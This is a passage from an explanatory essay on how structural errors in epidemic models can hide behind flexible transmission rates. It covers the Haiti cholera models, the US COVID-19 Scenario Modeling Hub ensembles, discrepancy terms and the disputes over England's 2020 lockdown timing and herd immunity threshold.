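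The breakdown by department also showed that the improved model's overall success was partly misleading. The benchmark still did better in Artibonite and Nord, and nearly as well in Ouest and Centre. Those four departments account for more than 77% of reported cases. The improved model's advantage came mainly from places where cholera often disappeared and returned. The benchmark predicts poorly there because it uses only each department's own previous case count.

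Wheeler and colleagues found another weakness when they simulated Model 3 from the start without correction. The susceptible group shrank much faster than in the filtered version. The model tends to produce larger outbreaks than Haiti had, and the filter had been correcting for this each week. The researchers took this as a hint that the model was structurally mis-specified and advised caution, even though it had beaten its benchmark overall.

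### Immunity for 140 billion years

In the refitted Model 2, the best estimate for how long immunity lasts was 140 billion years, with a 95% interval from 1,410 years to infinity. The estimated rate of direct transmission between people was practically zero.

Wheeler and colleagues do not conclude that cholera leaves permanent immunity. Reported cases fell over several years, and Model 2 had no term for local interventions or any other gradual improvement. It could reproduce the decline only if the number of susceptible people kept falling, which permanent immunity makes possible. A constant parameter therefore compensated for the missing term, in the same way that a drifting β(t) can. The problem was easier to notice here because immunity lasting 1,410 years is far longer than a human life, whereas a transmission rate that drifts upwards by a few per cent a month looks plausible.

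The models also differed in the share of symptomatic cases that surveillance recorded. It was 68% in Model 1 and 98% in Model 3, while Model 2 kept the original study's fixed value of 20%. The share of infections that cause symptoms differed as well. Together, these differences meant that one reported case in a typical week represented about 1.5 infections in Model 1, 4 in Model 3 and 25 in Model 2. An estimate of how many Haitians remained susceptible would depend heavily on which of these ratios was right.

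### The new projections

Lee and colleagues ran every projection from the beginning of the fitted period. Wheeler and colleagues instead started Models 1 and 3 from their filtered states in January 2019, which were consistent with the latest counts. Free simulation from the beginning is the right way to test a model, but a forecast should start from the best estimate of the current state.

They report that each refitted model gave a moderate probability that cholera would disappear from Haiti. This result agrees much better with the absence of cases from 2019 to 2022 than the original projections did. Model 2 has no randomness, so they could show only one trajectory from it for each vaccination scenario.

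The result is good evidence that careful fitting can change a policy conclusion. It is less clear which improvement mattered most, because the refitted models differed from the originals in several ways. The starting point alone may explain much of the change in the conclusion. In the original study, the simulations that had no cases in 2019 and 2020 also had none until 2022. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that they had the benefit of hindsight, and their projections leave out uncertainty about the parameters.

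A poor fit is a reason to distrust a model, but it doesn't guarantee a worse forecast. Model 2 fitted far worse than its benchmark both before and after the reanalysis, yet its original projections were more consistent with the disappearance of cholera than those from Models 1 and 3.

Cholera then came back. According to *Cholera in Haiti*, an article from the Pan American Health Organization, the health ministry confirmed two cases on October 2, 2022, and by December 20 there were 18,469 suspected cases and 324 deaths. Lee and colleagues had warned that this could happen as immunity faded and children were born who had never had the disease. If the bacteria had been circulating unnoticed all along, the original models may have been right that true elimination was unlikely, even though they overestimated cases. If someone brought cholera back from abroad, elimination had probably happened.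 The case counts can't show which explanation is correct. Either way, the refitted Model 2 would have been a poor guide to the risk, because it had no births and practically no loss of immunity, so only fading vaccine protection would have replenished the susceptible group.

### Errors that no benchmark can reveal

A benchmark can reveal that a model fits worse than it should, but not that its structure is wrong when free rates have already made the fit perfect. If the modeller described reporting in the same way for both, the SIR and SIS models of the city with 1,000 infections a day would have the same likelihood, in total and in each week. Fresh simulations would not distinguish them, because the fitted β(t) already contains all the corrections. The AIC would penalise both models equally for their many free values.

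The tests become useful when the modeller limits how the rates can vary. If they allow only a seasonal cycle, for example, the wrong SIR model can't follow that city's flat case curve, and comparing it with a benchmark will reveal the poor fit. But the modeller needs evidence beyond the case counts to justify the restriction.

Even Model 1, the clearest success in Haiti, leaves such questions open. Its downward trend in transmission could reflect better hygiene, more cautious behaviour or something else that changed gradually. A decline in reporting could have produced the same pattern, but Wheeler and colleagues set that possibility aside because outside evidence suggested that reporting had held steady or improved. In Models 1 and 3, they also kept the original assumption that immunity lasts eight years instead of estimating its duration. Both models beat their benchmarks under that assumption,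 but nobody tested whether they would have done so with four years or twenty. The duration affects how soon Haiti would be vulnerable again.

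## Fourth view: use several models and state the structural error

If a modeller can't tell from case counts whether immunity to cholera lasts four years or twenty, they can run both versions and report both results. People who take the fourth view would do this routinely, so that projections include the uncertainty about structure. Modellers can also include this uncertainty by combining models from several teams in an ensemble, or by keeping a single model and adding an explicit term for its structural error.

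### How the Scenario Modeling Hub works

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has tested ensembles on an unusually large scale. It began in December 2020, and thirteen teams took part in its first sixteen rounds of projections, with four to nine teams in each round. Coordinators and health officials first agree on the scenarios, usually four, which combine two assumptions about one uncertain factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two about another, such as how easily a new variant spreads. Each team then fits its own model and projects weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 3 to 12 months under every scenario.

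The teams use the same scenarios but choose their own compartments and flows, so the differences between their results give some idea of how much structure matters. Structure is not the only cause of these differences, because the teams also calibrate their models differently.

The hub then has to combine the answers. Suppose one model projects 90 to 110 admissions and another projects 190 to 210. Averaging the ends of the two ranges gives 140 to 160, which neither model considers likely. This would make sense if both models were noisy estimates of the same thing. Howerton and colleagues explain that the hub came to see its models as competing accounts of the epidemic, and from the fourth round it used a version of the linear opinion pool, which averages probabilities instead:

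F(x) = [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + Fₙ(x)] / n

Here Fᵢ(x) is model i's probability that the outcome is x or lower. In the example, half of the pool's probability lies between 90 and 110 and half between 190 and 210, so the models' disagreement stays visible. The hub's version drops the highest and lowest probability at each value of x before averaging, which narrows the pooled distribution somewhat.

### How the ensemble scored

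Howerton and colleagues evaluated the 14 rounds that the hub released publicly between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had three outcomes, which gave 42 comparisons. The ensemble scored best in 19 of them and was in the top three in 39.

| | Cases | Admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of observations inside the ensemble's 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Same share for the median individual model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
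| Ensemble's error score relative to a no-change baseline | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble's error score relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

A 95% interval should contain 95% of observations, so the individual models' intervals were far too narrow. Pooling the models corrected much of this, but about one in five observations still fell outside the ensemble's interval, instead of one in twenty. The ensemble clearly beat a baseline that carried recent numbers forward unchanged. It did worse than a series of four-week forecasts, though these used newer data for most of the period. Hospitals most need warning when cases, admissions and deaths are about to rise, but the ensemble's central projection showed only 24% of those increases.

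Howerton and colleagues selected the weeks in which a scenario had stayed close enough to events to score. They first removed every week after an unforeseen variant became dominant, which eliminated 79 of 400 projection weeks. They then kept the scenarios whose assumptions about vaccination and variants came closest to later data. Where they had no data to check an assumption, such as how well people complied with restrictions, they kept both versions. Most of the remaining error should then come from the models.

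If the models were well calibrated and the selection was right, the selected projections should have scored better than the rest, but they did so in only 24 of the 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues take the other 18 as a sign that the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

### The missed summer wave of 2024

*Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports projections from nine teams for the year starting April 28, 2024. The teams considered three vaccination policies: no recommendation, a recommendation for high-risk groups only, and a recommendation for everyone aged six months or older. They combined each policy with a low and a high rate of immune escape, in which the virus evolved to evade 20% or 50% of existing immunity a year. At the high rate, the ensemble projected that the high-risk recommendation would prevent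 76,000 hospital admissions and the universal one 104,000.

All six scenarios put the main peak between December and mid-January, but a large wave peaked in mid to late August and the winter wave was smaller. In the scenarios that matched the universal recommendation actually adopted, weekly deaths still fell inside the 95% intervals about as often as they should have, even though the projected shape of the epidemic was wrong. The intervals were wide, ranging from 17,000 to 98,000 deaths for the year under the universal policy with high escape.

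Loo and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was that the scenarios required teams to assume immune escape proceeded at a constant rate or in frequent steps. In 2024, however, a variant that spread in summer had strong immune escape, and one that spread in winter had very weak escape. Loo and colleagues add that teams may have calibrated the seasonal terms in their models to compensate for the missing variation. That would have hidden the same omission in several models at once and exaggerated later seasonal rises.

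A year earlier, projections by Bi, Bandekar and colleagues (2025), who also contribute to the hub, had already had trouble with the timing of COVID-19 waves. *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024* reports that the projections captured the combined peak of the three diseases but missed the multiple waves of COVID-19.

### Scoring the difference between scenarios

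Loo and colleagues say that the value of their projections lies in comparing vaccination policies, and they expect the relative differences between policies to hold up despite the missed wave. They may be right, but the match with recorded deaths can't confirm it. Let e(A) be a model's error in projecting admissions with vaccination and e(B) its error in projecting them without. The error in the projected benefit is then

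e(B) − e(A)

If the vaccination campaign goes ahead, we can measure e(A) but not e(B). A model that overestimates admissions by 10,000 in both scenarios still gets the benefit right. If a model is correct with vaccination but 10,000 too high without it, it overstates the benefit by 10,000, and comparing it with the recorded admissions would not show the error. The SIR and SIS models of the hypothetical city had the same weakness, since they matched the same record but disagreed about vaccination.

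Many people caught COVID-19 during the summer wave and so had fresh immunity when vaccination began in September. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that models without that wave may have overestimated how many admissions the vaccines would prevent in 2024–25.

Howerton and colleagues did not evaluate the contrasts between scenarios, although they recognise that these matter most for decisions about an intervention. *Ensemble2* (Bay, St-Onge and colleagues, 2024) merges all four scenarios into a single projection to avoid choosing the most realistic one. This makes scoring simpler, but the merged projection no longer shows how policies differ. A miss is also hard to interpret, because it can mean either that the scenarios were too narrow or that most of the models were inadequate.

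Howerton and Lessler propose estimating the missing error from differences between places. If vaccine uptake varied from 30% to 50% across states, an analyst could regress admissions on uptake and estimate how many admissions each state would have had at either level. Alternatively, each team could rerun its model with the uptake each state actually reached, to see how the model's error changes with uptake. Because the teams now know what happened, they would have to keep that knowledge from influencing the reruns.

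Howerton and Lessler tested these methods on 50 simulated locations. Scoring only the closest scenario gave biased estimates of the models' errors. The reruns recovered the full distribution of errors in 14 of 20 cases, and the regression did so in 10 of 20. However, the simulated truth and all the models were versions of SIR, and they note that no fundamental part of the process was missing from the models. The results therefore don't show whether the methods could detect a missing flow, such as loss of immunity. In real data, states with high uptake also differ in other ways, which the regression would have to account for.

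Modellers continue to give policymakers projected differences between scenarios. In *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination Campaigns*, Nande, Larsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that vaccinating high-risk groups would prevent 90,000 hospital admissions between April 2025 and April 2026, with a 95% interval of 53,000 to 126,000. Extending vaccination to everyone eligible would prevent another 26,000. ECDC's *RSV Round 1 (2025/26)* compared ways of protecting newborns against respiratory syncytial virus with a baseline of no universal immunisation. Datta and colleagues ran AI-written simulators on vaccination and immune-escape scenarios.

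### When every model leaves out the same thing

The interval around Nande and colleagues' estimate can reflect disagreement among their eight teams, but not a mistake that all eight share. This is the main objection to ensembles. Suppose each model's error has two parts:

error of model i = c + uᵢ

Here c is the error shared by all the models, and uᵢ is the error specific to model i. If the separate errors are independent with a standard deviation of 20 admissions, averaging ten models reduces that standard deviation to about 6 but leaves a shared error of 30 unchanged. The spread between the models reflects only the separate errors, so ten models can agree closely and all be too high. The linear opinion pool preserves the spread, but it still gives little probability to an outcome that is unlikely under every model.

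For this reason, the four Haiti teams' agreement about nationwide vaccination was weak evidence. The hub had a similar failure with the Delta variant in summer 2021. Its scenarios covered Delta's true transmissibility, but the ensemble missed the timing and size of the wave and scored worse than in any other period. Howerton and colleagues list several likely causes, including vaccine protection that faded faster than expected and changes in behaviour after cases fell in early summer.

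The usual reply is that organisers can choose models that differ in the assumptions most likely to matter. Round 13 of the hub shows the benefit of such differences. Its scenarios specified the average duration of immunity and the minimum protection that remained, but not the exact path of the decline. Some models were highly sensitive to that path, and the teams' results differed substantially. The ensemble scored badly, but the disagreement showed users that the results depended on an unsettled assumption, which nine copies of one model would not have done.

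The number of compartments in each model is a poor measure of an ensemble's diversity. Siegenfeld and colleagues replaced an SEIR model with a nearly equivalent SIR model. They also showed that adding a group of infectious people without symptoms to an SEIR model can leave its trajectory unchanged if the modeller adjusts the other parameters. An ensemble of these models would look varied even though every model assumed that people were equally susceptible and mixed at random. Variation in susceptibility or social contacts can change the final size of the epidemic, and no single adjusted transmission rate can reproduce its effects. Most of the hub's thirteen models were compartmental, but two simulated individual people.

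Using more models doesn't guarantee better results. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes an Australian ensemble that combined about three models on average. It performed worst in the first Omicron wave, when all four teams contributed. That wave may have been harder to predict, so this is weak evidence about the value of the fourth model.

Another approach gives more weight to models that match the data. *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support* (Fiandrino, Paolotti and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly reselects simulated epidemics from the hub's influenza projections as new admissions data arrive. The result was more accurate than the original ensemble in the 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) averages an SEIR model with a Hawkes process,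 in which each case directly raises the expected number of later cases. These methods help when the models make different predictions about the data. If two models fit equally well, as SIR and SIS did in the city, the data can't change their relative weights, even if their predictions about vaccination differ widely.

### Britain and South Africa in the Omicron wave

Some critics want other methods used alongside mechanistic models. *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* (Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell, 2025) compares the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) with the South African Covid-19 Modelling Consortium.

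In December 2021, SAGE projected that Omicron would cause between 600 and 6,000 deaths a day in England at its peak if restrictions stayed as they were. The government left them unchanged, and deaths peaked at 202 a day. SAGE had relied on two mechanistic models from British universities. At the time, Streicher and colleagues made a much simpler estimate from deaths in Gauteng, the South African province where Omicron had already peaked. They adjusted for unrecorded deaths there, and their worst case was equivalent to 295 deaths a day in England.

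They also argue that earlier waves should have raised doubts about SAGE's upper figures of 6,000 deaths and 10,000 admissions a day, which imply that 60% of hospital patients would die. The corresponding share in England had fallen from 43% in the first wave to 32% with the Alpha variant and 16% with Delta, and it was 10% in the Omicron wave.

The South African consortium's early forecasts were inaccurate, so in the second wave it stopped issuing model-based projections and tracked a set of indicators instead. From the third wave, it used mechanistic models for longer projections and descriptive models, which extend current trends, for short forecasts. Streicher and colleagues credit this combination for the consortium's better performance with Omicron, but they give no scores for its projections.

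The comparison is a good reason to check a mechanistic model against a quite different method, but it is weaker evidence about structure. The implausible death rate suggests that SAGE's models assumed the virus was more severe than it was, which is an error in a parameter. The simple estimate did well largely because it used data from a place where the wave had already happened. Restrictions stayed unchanged, as in the scenario, but people may have been more cautious than the models assumed. Streicher and colleagues also produced the better forecast themselves and chose two episodes in which SAGE had done badly.

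Influenza forecasting provides a more systematic comparison of models. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently best, but the combined forecast ranked among the top performers every year. These results apply to forecasts, however, and Streicher and colleagues accept that descriptive models are usually less useful for predicting what an intervention will do. Such a model could have checked SAGE's projection for unchanged restrictions, but not its projections for tighter ones.

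They also complain that a range can be too wide to use. Before England lifted restrictions in July 2021, SAGE projected a peak of between 100 and 10,000 hospital admissions a day. The actual peak of about 1,000 was inside the range, but a hospital manager could hardly have planned for both ends of it. Differences between policies can be less uncertain than the totals, because some errors cancel. Assuming high immune escape and no vaccine recommendation, the hub projected 18,000 to 115,000 deaths in 2024–25, but it estimated that universal vaccination would prevent 4,000 to 14,000. The narrower range is more useful for choosing a policy, provided the models don't share a mistake about vaccination.

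### Adding a term for the model's own error

A discrepancy term is an attempt to allow for what the available models all miss. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) introduced the standard version in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. In its simplest form,

observation = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

The simulator's output, η, depends on the conditions x, such as the date or the policy, and on the parameters θ. The noise, ε, is an independent error in each measurement. The discrepancy, δ(x), is the gap between reality and the simulator at its best parameter values. Unlike noise, the discrepancy tends to persist, so if a model's output is too low this week because the model omits a flow, it will probably be too low next week.

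δ(x) is unknown, so analysts usually treat it as a Gaussian process, a random smooth curve. They specify how large it is likely to be and how quickly it can change, often without assuming that the model is too high or too low. Calibration then estimates the curve and the parameters together. In an epidemic model, this would move some of the correction out of the transmission rate β(t) and into a separate term that users can see.

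Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied how well this works in 2014, using a simple example that O'Hagan also presents in *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015). A machine turns effort into work. Its output is proportional to effort in the simulator, but the real machine loses a growing share to friction as effort increases. Suppose the true output is 0.65x/(1 + x/20) and the analyst measures it at efforts x from 0 to 4. The machine's efficiency without friction is 0.65, but a straight line through the data has a slope of about 0.57. More measurements make the analyst more certain of 0.57, because the slope is the only part of the simulator that can adjust for the lost output.

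Adding a discrepancy term removes the false confidence. The analyst can now explain the same data by an efficiency of 0.57 with almost no discrepancy, or by 0.65 with a discrepancy that becomes more negative as effort increases. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that the term gave sound predictions within the range of the data, but recovered the true efficiency only when they supplied realistic prior information about the discrepancy. For example, knowing that friction has little effect at low effort and always reduces output would help.

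mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, a guide for people who build such models, warns that judging the discrepancy can be difficult and subtle. Epidemic modellers sometimes do know something useful about it. If they suspect that an SIR model wrongly omits the loss of immunity, they can expect its long-term projections to be too low, by an amount that grows as more people recover. But anyone who knows that much could add the missing flow and run the model with several durations of immunity, which would also show how the error depends on the policy.

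The discrepancy is hardest to estimate under a new policy, because the data show it only under past conditions. In the hypothetical city, the SIR model with a free β(t) matched every recorded case, so the estimated discrepancy would be zero. But if infection left no immunity, the model's projection would be about 600 infections a day too low just after the vaccination campaign. The modeller would need evidence from outside the case record, such as data on reinfections, to know that the projection needed an allowance of that size.

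## Does a hidden error change the policy answer? Disputes over COVID-19

In the hypothetical city, a wrong assumption about immunity reversed the ranking of two policies. This is harder to show for a real epidemic, because nobody knows its true structure. The nearest thing to a test is a dispute in which researchers fit different models to much the same data and disagree about policy. Two such disputes concern COVID-19 in England in 2020. One is about whether the March lockdown made the first wave start to decline, and the other is about how many people had to catch the virus before infections would fall without restrictions.

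### The Imperial College estimates

The first dispute began in December 2020 with a model in *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2020). Most of them worked at Imperial College London, whose earlier projections had helped to justify the lockdown. Their model extends the SEIR model to 19 groups (17 age groups, care home residents and care home staff), each with 36 compartments, including hospital wards and intensive care. That makes 684 compartments for each of England's seven health service regions. Knock and colleagues fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, virus tests and antibody surveys.

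The journal version, *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), gives an R0 of 2.8. By the middle of the first lockdown, the reproduction number (R) had fallen to 0.68. Restrictions in September and October, such as a six-person limit on gatherings, slowed transmission in most regions but left R above 1. R dropped to 0.88 during the less strict November lockdown. Knock and colleagues concluded that only national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1.

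They then reran the fitted model with different start and end dates for the first lockdown. With the actual dates, the model gave 48,600 deaths up to July 1, 2020. Starting the lockdown one week earlier reduced this to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400), and starting it one week later raised it to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700). Changing the end date made much less difference. Keeping the lockdown for two more weeks would have prevented an estimated 8,300 deaths by December 2.

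All these results depend on how the transmission rate β(t) could change. Knock and colleagues built it from straight segments whose slope could change on only 12 dates, chosen to match government announcements and measures. In March 2020 those dates were the 16th (advice to work from home), the 23rd (lockdown announced) and the 25th (lockdown in full effect). The slope could not change on the 4th, when a public information campaign began, the 13th, when people with symptoms had to start isolating, or the 20th, when schools, pubs and restaurants closed.

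### A freer transmission rate

In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, the statisticians Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the December 2020 model and relaxed this assumption by replacing the straight segments with a spline, a smooth curve with 80 adjustable coefficients. A penalty discourages unnecessary bends, but its strength can vary over time, so the curve can turn sharply where the data support it.

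Wood and Wit also corrected two delays in the original model by Knock and colleagues, which had an average incubation period of 4.6 days and an average of 4 days from first symptoms to hospital. The study that Knock and colleagues cited for the incubation period reported a mean of 5.5 days, and Wood and Wit used 5.8 from a review of several studies. The 4 days from symptoms to hospital was a median. The model uses an exponential distribution for these times, so their mean is 1.44 times their median. The cited medians were 5 days for men and 4 for women, which gives a mean of about 6.5 days.

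A third change shortened the generation interval, the time between one infection and the next. The original model kept people infectious until hospital admission, which made this interval longer than most studies report. Wood and Wit reduced it to 6.2 days by adding a stage for people who are ill but no longer infectious. They also changed the assumptions about noise. In the original, a day with 200 expected deaths had a standard deviation of about 140, compared with 14 from chance alone, so the data had little influence on the fit.

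Wood and Wit applied the changes one after another, keeping the new noise assumptions throughout:

| Version of the model | R around the first lockdown |
|---|---|
| Original, December 2020 | Well above 1 on the eve of lockdown |
| With a free β(t) | About 1 on the eve of lockdown |
| With a shorter generation interval as well | Falls below 1 slightly later, if anything |
| With the corrected delays as well | Below 1 some days before lockdown |
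| With a weaker smoothing penalty as well | Still below 1 before lockdown |

The free β(t) therefore explains only part of the change in the result. On its own, it left R close to 1 on the eve of lockdown, which would not settle the argument. The rest of the change came from correcting the delay between infection and hospital admission. The correction raised the average delay from 8.6 to 12.3 days, so the same admissions imply that infections peaked almost four days earlier.

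Most of the errors described so far stayed hidden because a rate was too flexible. Here a rate that was too rigid led to the conclusion, and allowing it more flexibility helped to reverse that conclusion. When β(t) can change only on policy dates, any change in people's behaviour has to appear at one of those dates, whatever caused it. The wrong formula for β(t) in the simulations by Cazelles and colleagues was misleading in much the same way.

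If transmission dropped suddenly on March 24, the first full day of lockdown, a smooth curve fitted to the data would start falling before then. Wood and Wit therefore repeated the analysis with the smoothing penalty cut to a quarter of its strength. The result is reassuring but can't be conclusive, because the time from infection to hospital or death varies so much that even a sudden drop in infections looks gradual in the data. Their model also has visible errors in hospital occupancy in the two northern regions, which they attribute partly to people who caught the virus in hospital, whom neither model represents.

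The better evidence comes from REACT-2, a survey that does not depend on either model. It tested a random sample of people in England for antibodies and asked those who tested positive when their symptoms began. Wood and Wit moved these dates back by 5.8 days to estimate when people caught the virus. New infections peaked about nine days before lockdown, and R fell below 1 four days before it, on March 20. (Infections can peak while R is still above 1 if contacts are falling faster than the number of infectious people is growing.) The dates rely on people's memories, however. A peak around March 15 would precede even the government's advice to work from home, so either the public had already become much more cautious or the dates are off by a few days.

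Wood and Wit's paper was still under review when the journal version of the Imperial study appeared. By Wood and Wit's account, Knock and colleagues had by then added a similar stage before hospital and estimated the noise instead of fixing it, but had kept the 12 dates, the incubation period and the time to hospital. The journal version showed R falling below 1 before lockdown in London, though not in the other regions. It did not cite Wood and Wit. The Imperial team's next major model, in Perez-Guzman, Knock and colleagues (2023), *Epidemiological drivers of transmissibility and severity of SARS-CoV-2 in England*, again has set dates at which contact rates can change. The paper similarly concludes that before vaccines, only stringent restrictions effectively limited transmission.

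An earlier Imperial study of 11 European countries had already led to a similar dispute. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) let R change only when a government introduced a measure, and they credited lockdowns with most of the fall in R. In *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) reran the study's code. They agreed that the measures had reduced transmission, but concluded that the model could not reliably measure the effect of each one.

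Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, criticise the assumption that R stays constant during a lockdown. At first most infections are among people who are staying at home, who soon run out of household members to infect, so the average R falls. Key workers, who still go out, then account for a growing share of infections and infect more people each, so the average rises again. A constant R can't capture this fall and rise. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that UK infections surged until lockdown, while an analysis by Wood estimated that they peaked well before it. Both used essentially the same delay from infection to death, so the disagreement probably comes from the restriction on R.

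### Deaths under an earlier lockdown

Wood and Wit do not offer their own estimate of deaths under an earlier lockdown, because they think neither version of the model can provide one. The fitted β(t) combines the effects of government measures, the weather and people's own caution. England also introduced five sets of measures between March 4 and March 24, too close together for anyone to separate their effects. If R fell below 1 before the lockdown, the lockdown can't have caused that fall, though Wood and Wit stress that it may still have reduced transmission further. They also object that the Imperial team compared free simulations of other lockdown dates with a filtered curve.

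The estimate became prominent anyway. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, modelling shows that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England. That figure is the difference between 48,600 deaths and the 25,600 estimated with the earlier lockdown. The published interval for the reduction is about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths, and it doesn't include uncertainty about the model's structure.

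In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the wording of the inquiry's executive summary, which stated that modelling had "established" the result. Its director general's letter to the inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, also explained that the scenario moved the voluntary measures of March 16 a week earlier as well as the lockdown, as Neil Ferguson, a senior member of the Imperial team, had confirmed. The paper had not made this explicit. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He added that the inquiry's finding on timing rested on all the evidence it had heard and did not change.

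Ferguson's clarification narrows the dispute over the number. Suppose infections double every three and a half days until a certain date and then decline. Moving that date a week earlier cuts the total to a quarter, so if all the measures move together, it matters little whether the advice or the legal order caused the decline. If only the order moves, the benefit depends on how much it added to what people were already doing, and neither fit can separate the order's effect from the effect of that existing behaviour. Even the calculation for all the measures assumes that people's own caution, which is part of β(t), would also have come a week earlier.

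### When the most susceptible people catch the virus first

Outside care homes, the Imperial model and Wood and Wit's version both treat people of the same age as equally easy to infect. Gomes and colleagues (2022) argued in *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2 lowers the herd immunity threshold* that this leaves out an important reason epidemics slow down. The people who are easiest to infect, or who have the most contacts, tend to catch the virus first, so those who remain are harder to infect.

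Suppose a fifth of a population is 16 times as easy to infect as everyone else. By the time half of this group has caught the disease, about 4% of the others have caught it too. In total, 13% of the population has caught it, but R has fallen by 41%. In a model where everyone is alike, R would have fallen by 13%.

Wood and colleagues set out the general mathematics. Let S be the share of the population that is still susceptible, and suppose susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of skewed curves, with an average of 1 and a variance of 1/k. As an epidemic spreads, the average susceptibility of the people who remain falls to S^(1/k). The rate of new infections depends on how many people remain multiplied by their average susceptibility, so at normal levels of contact

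R = R0 S^λ, where λ = 1 + 1/k

If people differ in their number of contacts instead, λ is 1 + 2/k, because someone with many contacts is both more likely to catch the virus and more likely to pass it on. If everyone is alike, λ is 1 and the formula is the usual one. Setting R to 1 gives the immunity threshold, 1 − R0^(−1/λ). The share x who would catch the virus in an uncontrolled epidemic satisfies

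x = 1 − [1 + (λ − 1)R0 x]^(−1/(λ − 1))

According to Wood and colleagues, the age differences in the models that advised the UK government correspond to a λ of about 1.2, whereas Gomes and colleagues estimated 2.9 for England and Scotland. With the Imperial team's R0 of 2.8, the formulas give very different results:

| Variation between people | λ | Immunity threshold | Share infected without control |
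|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 64% | 92% |
| By age only | 1.2 | 58% | 86% |
| Estimate by Gomes and colleagues | 2.9 | 30% | 49% |

We cannot tell from a case curve which row is right, because caution can produce the same slowdown. If c(t) is the level of contact relative to normal, then R = R0 c(t) S^λ. A modeller who assumes too small a λ can still match the curve by making c(t) fall further, but will then attribute to restrictions some of the slowdown caused by the loss of the most susceptible people.

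Antibody data limit how large this mistake can be. The Imperial estimates of 48,600 deaths and a fatality rate of 0.8% to 1% imply that about a tenth of England's population caught the virus in the first wave. With a λ of 2.9, those infections would lower R from 2.8 to about 2.1 at normal levels of contact. To reach the 0.68 that Knock and colleagues estimated for mid-April, people would still have had to cut transmission by about two thirds, or by nearly three quarters if everyone were alike. Knock and colleagues write that immunity played a minimal role in the decline. Varied susceptibility would make that role larger, but changes in behaviour and policy would still account for most of the fall.

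The second wave did not settle the argument about the threshold. Perez-Guzman and colleagues estimate that 7.9% of England's population was immune in early September 2020 and 12.6% on December 8. Both figures are well below 30%, so both accounts predict a new wave once contacts increase. However, the wave is evidence against any claim that England had reached its threshold by that summer.

The virus then changed. Perez-Guzman and colleagues estimated R0 at 4.2 for the Alpha variant and 7.2 for Delta. With a λ of 2.9, these values raise the threshold to 39% and 49%. Vaccination also began in December 2020. Unlike infection, it does not reach the most susceptible people first, so the formula does not apply to the immunity it provides. The long Delta wave of 2021 is therefore a poor test of the original estimate.

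### A second epidemic helps, and can mislead

Mohammed's doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, *On the Simultaneous Inference of Susceptibility Distributions and Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* (2026), used simulations to study whether data could separate the two explanations. Gomes was one of the supervisors. When susceptibility varied in the simulated population, a model that assumed it was uniform could fit the epidemic so far but overestimated how much of the slowdown was due to restrictions, and its forecasts were then wrong.

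Allowing for variation was not enough, because with data from one epidemic, a model with high variation and mild restrictions fitted about as well as one with low variation and strict restrictions. Mohammed therefore fitted two related epidemics together, one large and one small, assuming they shared some parameters. This made the estimates much more precise. Suppose two regions cut contacts by the same proportion, one after 5% of people have caught the virus and the other after 20%. R will be 16% lower in the second region if everyone is alike, but 39% lower if λ is 2.9.

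But the modeller also has to assume a shape for the distribution of susceptibility. Mohammed compared the gamma distribution with the lognormal, another skewed curve, giving both the same average and the same relative spread. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the gamma formula is a good approximation for many other distributions, but Mohammed found it inadequate when variation was moderate or high, because the two shapes could then give peaks of different sizes on different dates. A model with the wrong shape could still fit well because the estimate of how much people vary shifted to compensate. Fitting two epidemics together then narrowed the uncertainty interval around the wrong value without exposing the error.

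For forecasting, assuming the wrong shape for the variation generally did less harm than ignoring variation altogether. This is a good reason to include some variation even when its exact form is unknown, but it does not make the estimated threshold reliable. When Mohammed applied the method to first-wave deaths in England and Scotland, the estimated variation still depended on how the model represented restrictions, the assumed delay from infection to death and the prior assumptions. With only two epidemics, there was little data to correct a poor choice.

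### Which policy answers moved

The advice to act early in a fast-growing epidemic held under all these changes because it depends mainly on how quickly infections were growing, which the models have to match. The claim that only a legal stay-at-home order could bring R below 1 was less robust. The inquiry's summary says the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced restrictions sooner.

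Some answers changed even between the two versions of the Imperial model:

| | December 2020 version | July 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in first-wave deaths with lockdown a week earlier | 57% | 47% |
| Deaths prevented by ending the first lockdown two weeks later | 9,800 | 8,300 |
| R in the second lockdown without immunity from the first wave | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Effect of halving care home visits on residents' deaths | 44% fewer | No marked change |

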